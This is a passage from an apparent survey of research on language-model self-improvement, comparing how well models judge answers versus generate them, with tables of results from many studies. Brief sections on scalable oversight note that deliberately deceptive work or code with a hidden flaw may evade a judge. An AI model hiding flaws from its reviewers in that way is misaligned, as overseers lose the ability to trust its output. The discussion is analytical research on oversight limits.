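| Qwen-2 | 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 | 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 | 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% |

The relative gap grew with training compute, while the absolute gap had no clear trend. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but their results fit this only roughly. In the Qwen-1.5 family, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller relative gap than the 4-billion-parameter one.

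The researchers also conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. The gaps for the three models they single out were below one point with written judgements or a tournament. But two of the three did better when the researchers used the probability of "Correct" and kept the top 30% of answers to each question. The smallest Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points and the smallest Llama-2 gained 2.3.

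The same method was unreliable in larger models. Keeping the top 20% of answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model but lowered it by 5.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. The gap therefore depends on both the model and how developers ask for the judgement. Combining methods often widened the gap. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points individually, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

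When one model wrote and another judged, stronger judges produced larger gaps and stronger writers produced smaller ones, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to detect. A weaker model could sometimes help a stronger one, but not reliably.

### Trivia and Sudoku

The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Across 3,610 questions, the models' accuracy ranged from about 6% to 46%, but no model's gap reached one point and some were negative. Song and colleagues think a model that hasn't learned a fact has little basis for recognising it.

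Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a stage of learning at which this explanation fails. They taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, through repeated paraphrases. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. With enough repetition, most learned to do both, and the difference disappeared. Later training on unrelated facts brought the difference back, because the models' ability to produce the facts declined faster than their ability to confirm them.

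A similar difference appears in a newer commercial model. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. According to the filtering formula, filtering at these rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers made up the false scores, and a model may find its own wrong guesses harder to reject. They did not test whether filtering would improve the model's answers. Still, the result suggests that the near-zero average gap on trivia could hide a useful gap on facts that a model has partly learned.

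On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, most models had gaps close to zero or below it. This surprised Song and colleagues, who had expected large gaps because checking a completed grid takes far less work than solving one. The main exception was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2, where filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained 5.5 points from a base of 1.7%, but Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of the same size gained nothing. Filtering doesn't help a model that can't check the rules reliably, even when they are easy to check in principle. The researchers suspect that the models had seen much less checking of Sudoku than of arithmetic during training.

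### Why repeated rounds stop helping

If a judge's error rates never changed, repeated filtering would eventually remove every mistake. A judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would multiply the odds of a correct answer by 8/3 in each round, raising accuracy from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%.

Song and colleagues did not see this when they trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the models' own filtered answers to GSM8K questions. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last longer in larger models. On MATH, a harder set of problems, this took four rounds. When the judge used the probability of "Correct" instead of written reasons, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

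The filtering example shows how this can happen. Suppose the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and the first round accepts 32 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. If the new policy writes only answers of these kinds, the judge will accept all of them in the next round. Its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers will both be 1. Accuracy will stay at 64% because the policy now makes only mistakes that the judge misses, even though the judge is no worse than before. Real judges vary somewhat, so a few more rounds can still help. But when Song and colleagues collected 64 verdicts on each answer, the larger models almost always gave the same verdict.

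The answers also became less varied. Pass@$k$ is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Over successive rounds it rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, so the model was more often right on its first attempt but stopped producing some rare correct answers. These losses occurred with a 72-billion-parameter judge but not when the researchers filtered with true answers, which suggests that they came from wrong answers that passed the filter rather than from filtering itself.

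The experiment also shows why a rise in accuracy can overstate self-improvement. In the first round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more than the gap predicted. The extra gain came from learning to state answers in the format the benchmark required.

### Replications with newer models

Song and colleagues compared 21 models from 2023 or 2024 on GSM8K, and the scaling pattern was already uncertain then. When they repeated part of the study on chat models, the relative gap grew with model size in only one of three families, and that family had just three models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from later work that the gap is not universal and depends on the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both the writer and the judge.

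Newer results in creative writing give some support to the original pattern. Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-5.2 may share some of the smaller models' preferences.

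Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They gave a model only unlabelled problems and compared training on its own verdicts with training on true answers. The problems were Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must use their statements to work out who does which. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

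In the basic method, the model writes eight solutions to a puzzle and judges each one 16 times. A solution counts as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts approve it, and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The researchers discard the rest, pair correct solutions with wrong ones, and train the model on these preference pairs with DPO. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on puzzles with two or three people, and in some runs then on puzzles with four or five. The test puzzles had two to eight people.

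| Training | Accuracy with the model's own verdicts | Accuracy with true answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One stage, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Second stage, 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% |

At both stages, training on the model's own verdicts produced about 62% of the improvement that training on true answers did. This slightly overstates the benefit of self-evaluation, because the 44.8% comes from the best of four approval thresholds in the second stage. On puzzles with six to eight people, which were harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 20.6%, compared with 28.2% after training on true answers.

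Other models had different results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 17.3% to 19.4% when trained on its own verdicts and to 30.6% when trained on true answers, so self-evaluation produced about a sixth of the gain from true answers. Gemma 3 1B rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at the best threshold and got worse at the other three. Gemma 3 12B came closest to matching the results of training on true answers. It revised solutions in response to its own criticism, and the training data paired each rejected solution with an accepted revision. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one stage of training on true answers.

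Qi and colleagues also measured the judges directly, on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions for each model:

| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, before training | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B, after one round | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B, after one round | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

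The smaller model had almost no signal to learn from, which fits its failure to improve. The larger model had a weak signal, though the difference of 0.10 could be chance with so few solutions. The larger model started with 62.0% accuracy on puzzles like those used in training, and the filtering formula predicts 67% accuracy for the solutions its judge accepts. After one round of DPO, which also learns from the rejected solutions, the model reached 70.9%.

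The formula greatly overestimates the gain from the next round. With the improved judge, it predicts a rise from 71% to 89%, but a second round on the same puzzles reached only 74.2%. The remaining mistakes may have been harder to detect than those used to test the judge. The pooled rates may also reflect how well the judge tells easy puzzles from hard ones, which would not help it choose between two solutions to the same puzzle.

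The model mainly became more reliable. Over three rounds, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share of puzzles it could solve in at least one of 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. This fits the account of self-improvement as sharpening, although, unlike Song and colleagues' models, this one didn't lose variety.

A judge's raw accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the gain. In tests on 60 questions per subject with several prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma correctly judged 81–89% of mathematics solutions but only 53–60% of puzzle solutions. Yet training on its own judgments of a large set of mostly mathematical questions raised its MATH-500 score only from 75.8% to 77.4%. One reason is that the model already solved most of these problems. When three-quarters of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate but provides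 no training signal. The training questions also included proofs and other open-ended problems, on which the judge may have been less reliable.

### A judge that helps on one task and harms on another

A judge that succeeds on one task may not be useful on another. Lin trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images, using two of Google's Gemini models as fixed judges, separate from the policy. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and the answers the judge scored highest and lowest became a preference pair for DPO.

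This method improved Qwen3-VL-4B's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, by 9.6 points on the questions used in training and by 8.0 points on 300 new ones. On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on 200 new ones, across six combinations of policy and judge. Measuring progress only on the training questions would have made the method appear to work on MMMU.

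The judge's mistakes only partly explain the small loss in accuracy on new questions. Preference pairs ordered by the true answers raised accuracy by 6.7 points on the training questions but by only 0.8 points on the new ones, so most of what the policy could learn from the training questions did not apply to others. The judge's mistakes were enough to outweigh that 0.8-point gain.

Lin separates the two causes by treating each training update as a direction in the space of the model's weights and measuring two angles. The first is between the judge's update and the update from true labels on the same training questions. The second is between that true-label update and the true-label update on new questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small step in the judge's direction is guaranteed to help on new questions. In the case Lin measured on MathVista, they added up to 79°. In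 one MMMU case they added up to 140°, which neither guarantees improvement nor rules it out, but a direct comparison showed the judge's update pointing slightly away from improvement on new questions.

The preference pairs were often poor. In one of the combinations on MMMU, the preferred answer was correct in only 41% of pairs. The judge chose a wrong answer over a correct one in 12%. Both answers were wrong in the remaining 47% or so, and from these the policy learned to prefer one wrong answer to another.

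Lin's remedy is to keep a pair only if the judge gives the winning answer a high score, usually at least 0.9 out of 1. In an analysis of one combination, keeping the 40% of pairs with the highest-scoring winners raised the share of correct winners from 52% to 87%. Keeping the 40% with the largest difference between the two scores, a more obvious test of confidence, lowered the share to 47%, perhaps because a large difference can simply mean that the losing answer was very bad.

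This filter changed the average result on new MMMU questions from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0, and all six combinations did better with it than without it. The differences are small for a test of 200 questions, but the pattern recurred on ScienceQA, another set of questions about images, where training lowered accuracy on new questions by 1.2 points without the filter and raised it by 2.3 with it.

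For one combination, Lin repeated the training three times and compared filtering the judge's pairs with correcting their labels. The untrained model scored 51.4% on the new questions. Training on all the pairs lowered the score to 50.5% with the judge's labels and 51.2% with true labels. Filtering the pairs but keeping the judge's labels raised it to 54.0%, and using true labels on the filtered questions added another 0.8 points. Here, the choice of training questions mattered more than the accuracy of the labels.

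## Is judging easier than generating?

A model can improve by learning from its own judgments only if they contain information that its answers don't already reflect. Developers usually expect this, because checking work seems easier than doing it. Researchers have defended this expectation with arguments from computer science, psychology and everyday life, and since 2022 they have tested it on language models. Most of the arguments are about computers or people in general, but the success of training depends on what the particular model being trained can do.

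### Why checking seems easier

Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes a minute, but solving the puzzle may take many attempts. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it.

A second argument is that recognition can be easier than recall. People can often pick a name from a list when they can't recall it unaided, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models have a similar advantage. A model only has to choose between yes and no to confirm that Paris is the capital of France, but it has to choose words from its whole vocabulary to produce the answer.

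Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, extended the claim to most human work and made it a foundation of OpenAI's plans for AI safety. If evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance can supervise work that they couldn't do themselves. He gave the examples of sports fans, who can follow a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers, who can compare phones they couldn't build. His most quantitative example was academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them.

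Leike also gave exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes tasks where checking is easier than generating, about as hard, or harder. Checking whether a large website works is far easier than building it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet invented in a moment may take years to test.

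Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Anyone can grade a competition problem with an answer key, and a computer can grade code with good test cases. But these external checks make grading easy because somebody has already done the hard part, so they are poor evidence about a reference-free judge.

### Problems chosen for being checkable

Some alignment researchers object that the intuition that judging is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. People mostly buy, outsource and compete at things whose quality they can see, so checkable tasks come to mind first.

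Their counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is easy, since a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But checking whether an arbitrary program halts may be impossible, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

Defenders reply that this objection compares writing one easy program with checking all possible programs. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, a twelve-inch pile is easy to make and check. A pile of 6.0000001 inches is very hard to check, but you can send it back and ask for a taller one. Likewise, a judge can reject any program it can't confirm will halt, or require a proof that it does.

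They also point out that judging can be easier than generating and still be hard. For example, finding every security flaw in a program is hard, but writing a program without any may be harder. Once someone points out a particular flaw, others can usually confirm it.

The remaining disagreement is about deception. A judge can reject work it can't check only if it recognizes that it can't check it. For example, a program may seem certain to halt but contain a hidden endless loop. Confirming every reported flaw doesn't show that no others remain. Successful deceptions are also hard to notice, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare.

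Rejecting uncertain answers has a drawback in training too, because the policy then learns mostly from answers simple enough for the judge to evaluate.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Judging is easier than generating" can mean three things:

- Checking a solution takes less computation than finding one.
- People find it easier to evaluate work than to produce it.
- A given language model judges answers more accurately than it writes them.

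The halting example concerns computation, and most of Leike's examples concern people, so neither settles what a language model can do. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* argues that the classical argument from computation should be irrelevant to these models, because they work by approximate retrieval. Sudoku grids, for example, are quick to check, but most of the models that Song and colleagues tested gained nothing from checking their own solutions.

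Self-training needs a judge that accepts a larger share of the policy's correct answers than of its wrong ones, but it doesn't strictly need any of the three claims to be true. Such a judge can be less accurate than the policy. Suppose 80 of a policy's 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The judge is right about 72% of the answers, compared with the policy's accuracy of 80%, but 88% of the answers it accepts are correct. An experiment can therefore refute the claim that a model judges more accurately than it generates without showing that self-training will fail.

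### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test that separated judging into two skills, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They fine-tuned five language models on human examples of several related tasks. Each model learned to summarise one aspect of a text, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw.

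In one example, a story features "king Steve" from the video game Minecraft. A summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention the game.

The researchers compared how well models generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them. A gap between generation and discrimination means that a model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. A gap between discrimination and critique means that it can tell something is wrong with an answer but can't explain what. They trained every model on all the tasks together so that it could use what it learned from one task in the others.

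Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers had fewer obvious flaws. People found about 50% more flaws in summaries with the models' help. But there was no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between how well they could tell good answers from bad and how well they could critique them, which suggests that even large models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words. Leike, who worked on the study, found this gap surprisingly small but worried that it did not shrink with model size.

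These models had learned to judge from thousands of human examples, so the results may not apply to a model that has only received a scoring prompt. The study also included four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers. Saunders and colleagues chose these tasks because checking a critique is easier than checking an answer on them, so the results don't show how common such tasks are.

A year later, West and colleagues described a "generative AI paradox", in which a model can produce work better than an expert's and still make mistakes in understanding that a non-expert would avoid. They measured understanding partly by asking models to pick the true answer from a list. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, point out that self-improvement is different because the model has to choose among its own answers, which may all be wrong.

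### Choosing among its own answers

Jiang and colleagues ran that test on 14 models. Each model wrote several answers to a question and then chose the best. The researchers compared the score of the chosen answer with that of an answer picked at random from the same set, which represents the model's ordinary performance. The difference is a generation-verification gap for a judge that keeps only one answer. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

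| Model | Task | Random answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | TriviaQA | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | GSM8K (arithmetic) | 42.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 93.6% | 94.3% |

Llama-2 7B did worse on trivia than it would have by choosing at random. Part of the fall may come from replies in the wrong format, which the researchers scored as the worst available answer. Averaged over all the models, choosing changed the score by less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks with percentage scores, and by 0.06 points out of ten on MT-Bench.

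Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing than at generating. The improvement was statistically significant in only two comparisons, both on TriviaQA. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out an improvement, and the strongest models improved slightly on almost every task.

The reported significance tests may also be too cautious. Llama-2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, or about 250 of 17,944 questions, with a reported p-value of 0.07. The researchers used McNemar's test, which can't give a p-value above about 0.04 for a gain of that size on the full set. The result is therefore stronger evidence of improvement than reported, though the gain was small.

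Two features of the experiment made judging hard. The candidate answers were often similar. In the researchers' example, three of the four are versions of "Utah", so most choices between them make no difference. The wrong answers were also mistakes that were already plausible to the model itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the second feature mattered by making the wrong answers easier to spot. On TriviaQA they replaced the wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and on GSM8K they multiplied or divided the wrong answers by 100. Choosing then beat generating by a wide margin on TriviaQA, and its advantage on GSM8K grew for every model tested. Tests with invented wrong answers can therefore make a judge look much better than it will be in self-training.

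The form of pretraining may also matter. Two older models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, learned partly by filling in missing stretches of text rather than only by predicting the next word. Choosing answers instead of generating them raised their scores by 4 to 6 points on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers avoid common misconceptions. But their training data also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

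*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026), a newer study, found a larger improvement despite its title. Jain had two models write eight solutions to each of 86 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct solution for 54.7% of the problems, but chose a correct solution for only 41.9%. Jain describes this shortfall as a ceiling on self-improvement.

To find out whether judging helped, we need to compare 41.9% with the accuracy of a single attempt. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of the improvement available from sampling. If that improvement runs from the accuracy of a single attempt to 54.7%, then a single attempt was right about 35% of the time:

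$$\frac{41.9-34.7}{54.7-34.7}=0.36$$

Choosing therefore added about 7 points, which is the generation-verification gap. A better judge could add up to another 13.

Jain also concludes that the shortfall grows as models become better at generating. But the study tested only two models, which is weak evidence of a trend, and the second, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered a larger share of the available improvement (43%) than the first. Using a different model as judge had an even smaller effect. A stronger judge from another model family raised the result by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points, a gain of three problems and a loss of two out of 86.

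### Multiple choice is a different task

"Judging" can mean choosing an answer from a list or deciding whether a single answer is right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls these discrimination and verification, and shows how they are related by imagining perfect performance at each.

A perfect verifier could answer any multiple-choice question by checking each option. But a perfect multiple-choice solver couldn't necessarily verify a single answer, because it can rely on the list containing a correct one. For example, it could find the right answer out of four by ruling out the other three, which only works if one of the four is known to be right.

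If a question has one correct answer, a perfect generator can verify a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two, so verification is no harder than generation apart from the comparison. This method fails when there are many correct answers, because a correct answer may differ from the generator's. The generator needs only one safe answer, while the verifier must also judge borderline cases. Chandak and colleagues compare this to darts, where a larger board is easier to hit but its exact edge may still be hard to trace. Similarly, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts.

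The researchers then measured all three abilities in Qwen models of several sizes, using difficult mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a set of questions on many subjects with up to ten options each. The models did far better at multiple choice than at generating answers. Their verification and generation scores were close, and smaller models were worse at verification.

Multiple-choice questions are easier partly because the options themselves give clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose answers without seeing the questions, and it was right 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. A high score can therefore come from spotting odd options rather than from knowing the subject.

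But the verification test was strict. A model got credit for a question only if it accepted the correct option and rejected every wrong one. If a judge is 95% accurate on each of ten options and its errors are independent, it will pass this test only 60% of the time. The largest models generated correct answers at about that rate. A judge can therefore be quite accurate on individual answers even when its verification and generation scores are similar. However, wrong options from an exam may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes.

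The same study shows how much an answer key helps. On the mathematics problems, the researchers measured each grader's agreement with the true results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the correct answers. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with them, because it only had to compare answers.

### Whether solving a question helps a model judge it

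If judging and generating use the same knowledge, a model should judge most accurately on questions it can answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Before You Judge* with 11 judges on 21 tasks, including mathematics, exam subjects and creative writing. The judges assessed three other models' answers to 100 questions sampled from each task.

Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. Models also seemed at first to be better at judging answers to questions they could solve themselves. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score (the measure used in the word-list experiments) was 89% when it judged answers to questions it could solve and 33% on the rest.

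That difference doesn't have to come from better judgement. Questions that one model can solve are often easy for others, so most of the answers to them are correct. If 80% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an F1 score of 89%. If 20% are correct, the same judge scores 33%. The judges did lean towards acceptance, each accepting on average 11 to 22 percentage points more answers than were correct.

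Lin and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of whether the answer under judgement was correct:

$$r_{GJ\mid A}=\frac{r_{GJ}-r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

- $G$ is 1 if the judge answers the question correctly itself, and 0 otherwise.
- $J$ is 1 if its verdict is right.
- $A$ is 1 if the answer it judges is correct.
- Each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two of these.

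The researchers report this figure for each judge on three datasets. In 25 of the 33 cases it was below 0.3, and it never reached 0.5. Whether a model could answer a question was thus a poor predictor of whether it would judge someone else's answer correctly.

The correlation is weak partly for a mathematical reason. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 80%, the ordinary correlation between the two can't exceed 0.46, because there are too few wrong answers to match the wrong verdicts. More importantly, a correlation doesn't show which task is easier, since a model could be better at judging than at generating on every dataset and still show no correlation between them.

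Giving each judge its own answer to the question as a reference strengthened the link. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. On MMLU-Pro, the reference improved the verdicts of judges that could answer more than half the questions themselves, but it worsened those of weaker judges, because a wrong reference leads a judge to reject correct answers.

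The stronger correlation largely results from the method, because a judge that compares each answer with its own will usually be right when its own answer is right. This can be useful, but the judge is then solving the problem and comparing answers, so the method loses any advantage judging might have had over generating.

Training a model to generate better answers also does not reliably make it a better judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that models that reason well are still weak at verifying their own answers, and that this imbalance persists as training proceeds.

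Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Bandyopadhyay's *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (June 2026) tested two models on questions about a passage that contained all the necessary information. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers. On three of four benchmarks, its answers were more accurate than its judgements. The exception was MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several facts from the passage.

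The models seemed to judge answers without checking them closely. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier parts of its text, and researchers can measure how much weight it gives each part. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and they gave very little to the answer they were judging. Attention is only an indirect sign of what a model uses, but these measurements fit the idea that the models approved answers by default. Fine-tuning the models on answering made them accept answers too readily, while fine-tuning them on judging made their own answers worse.

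The result covers only two models, and it doesn't rule out useful filtering. A judge that approved every answer would be as accurate as the answers, so a judge with lower accuracy must have rejected more correct answers than wrong ones. The answers it accepts can still be correct more often than the full set, as in the example with 80 correct answers.

### Judging what a model cannot generate

A model can also learn to judge answers it would almost never write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* for a judge that ranks answers by $s(y)$, the score in the DPO loss.

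It might seem that such a judge has to become a good generator, because it raises the score of a correct answer by making that answer more likely. Razin and colleagues show that the increase can be tiny. Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to prompt $x$. The score can place every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin of $\delta$ even when

$$\pi_\theta(C(x)\mid x)\;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(C(x)\mid x)$$

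With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both equal to 0.1, the multiplier is about 2.7. If the original model gave a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model might give it less than three times in a billion and still rank answers perfectly. The score compares each answer's probability with its own starting value, so a correct answer that has risen from one in a billion to 2.7 in a billion can outscore a wrong answer that has stayed at one in ten.

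The researchers confirmed this on the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks it ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, but it never produced a correct route, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is a clear case of a model judging answers it can't generate, but it learned from correct labels, which self-rewarding doesn't provide. Its skill at judging also wouldn't help it filter its own answers, since none of them are correct.

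*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (2026) looked for the same ability in mathematics without teaching it first. The researchers chose 51 AIME problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts each, and tested whether the model could still recognise valid reasoning about them. They pre-registered the test, fixing its design and success criteria in advance. The model failed every criterion, so they cancelled a planned experiment on a larger model.

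The researchers then compared valid solutions with corrupted ones in 17 measurements on models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring the probability each model assigned to the final answer. The corruption made almost no difference, and they concluded that models of this kind have a general limit on their ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

A reviewer noticed that the corrupted solutions still displayed the original final answer. Suppose a solution ends in 204 and someone alters a step in the middle. Because 204 still appears in the text, a model may assign it the same probability with or without the altered step, even if it has detected the error. The measurement therefore could not have shown that the model was sensitive to the reasoning.

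The researchers ran four new tests, including one that changed the displayed answer and one that asked for an explicit yes or no. In these tests, models responded to errors in the reasoning at every size where the researchers could confirm the result. Instruction-trained models' verdicts separated good reasoning from bad about five times as well as base models' verdicts did. The original pre-registered result still stands, but the new tests contradict the claim of a general limit.

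A model's verdict can also miss information that its internal activity contains. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes obtaining judgements from small models with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The small models generated poor answers, but their internal activity contained strong information about answer quality. A scoring prompt may therefore fail even when the model has the information needed to judge, although a probe must be trained on labelled examples to extract it.

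### How the answer depends on the task

The best evidence that judging can help comes from mathematical and logical tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how much models improved when a judge rejected some of their answers, and found larger gains on these tasks than on others. But training for reasoning reduced how much a model improved by judging its own answers, perhaps because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect.

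*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving in multi-step problems, programming and multiple-choice reasoning. This is compatible with the gains in mathematics and logic, which measure the improvement from rejecting answers. Rejecting answers can help even when a model verifies less accurately than it solves.

For facts, the answer depends on how often they appeared in the model's training. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. As with the invented facts, the models needed less exposure to a fact to confirm it than to produce it. Smaller versions of the same models had a wider gap between the two abilities, and longer reasoning didn't close it.

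Facts that change cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues taught models a new answer to replace an old one, the models began to write the new answer but still accepted both. The new training sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was now wrong. A judge with this weakness would approve outdated claims, including ones the same model would no longer make. The researchers also found signs of the problem in commercial models, which were worse at rejecting a false chart position for a song if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

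Bandyopadhyay's results suggest that judging an answer is not much easier than generating one when the model can read a passage that contains the answer. The model can find the answer directly, and checking it properly means reading the same passage again. Questions that combine several facts may be an exception, because the model can more easily make a mistake on its first attempt.

The evidence is weakest for writing, advice and other work without a correct answer. Models often prefer text from stronger models to their own, which suggests that they can recognise quality they can't produce. But they may be responding to length or polish, and there is no answer key to check their choices against. In Jiang and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4 as the grader, choosing among answers to open-ended requests raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 7.74 to 7.91 out of ten but lowered the scores of several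 weaker models.

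## How accurate model judges are and where they err

Much of the trust in model judges comes from a 2023 paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It found that when choosing between chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. That figure measures how well a judge's choices match people's preferences. Training also needs a judge that can detect mistakes, and newer benchmarks test this with questions that have a known better answer.

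### Scores on known answers

JudgeBench shows a judge one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Its labels come from answer keys for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, and from unit tests for code (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that the 32 judges whose verdicts came with the benchmark scored between 54% and 84%.

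The best recent judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, on pairs of answers from the broader RewardBench 2 benchmark, and on several collections of human votes. The last column below uses votes on difficult prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 (pairs) | MT-Bench votes | Arena-Expert votes |
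|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 94.4% | 72.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9% | 93.5% | 66.8% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% | 94.0% | 63.0% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% | 89.4% | 70.2% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.9% | 81.4% | 73.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59.7% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 59.5% |
| Average of all 21 | 73.2% | 84.6% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

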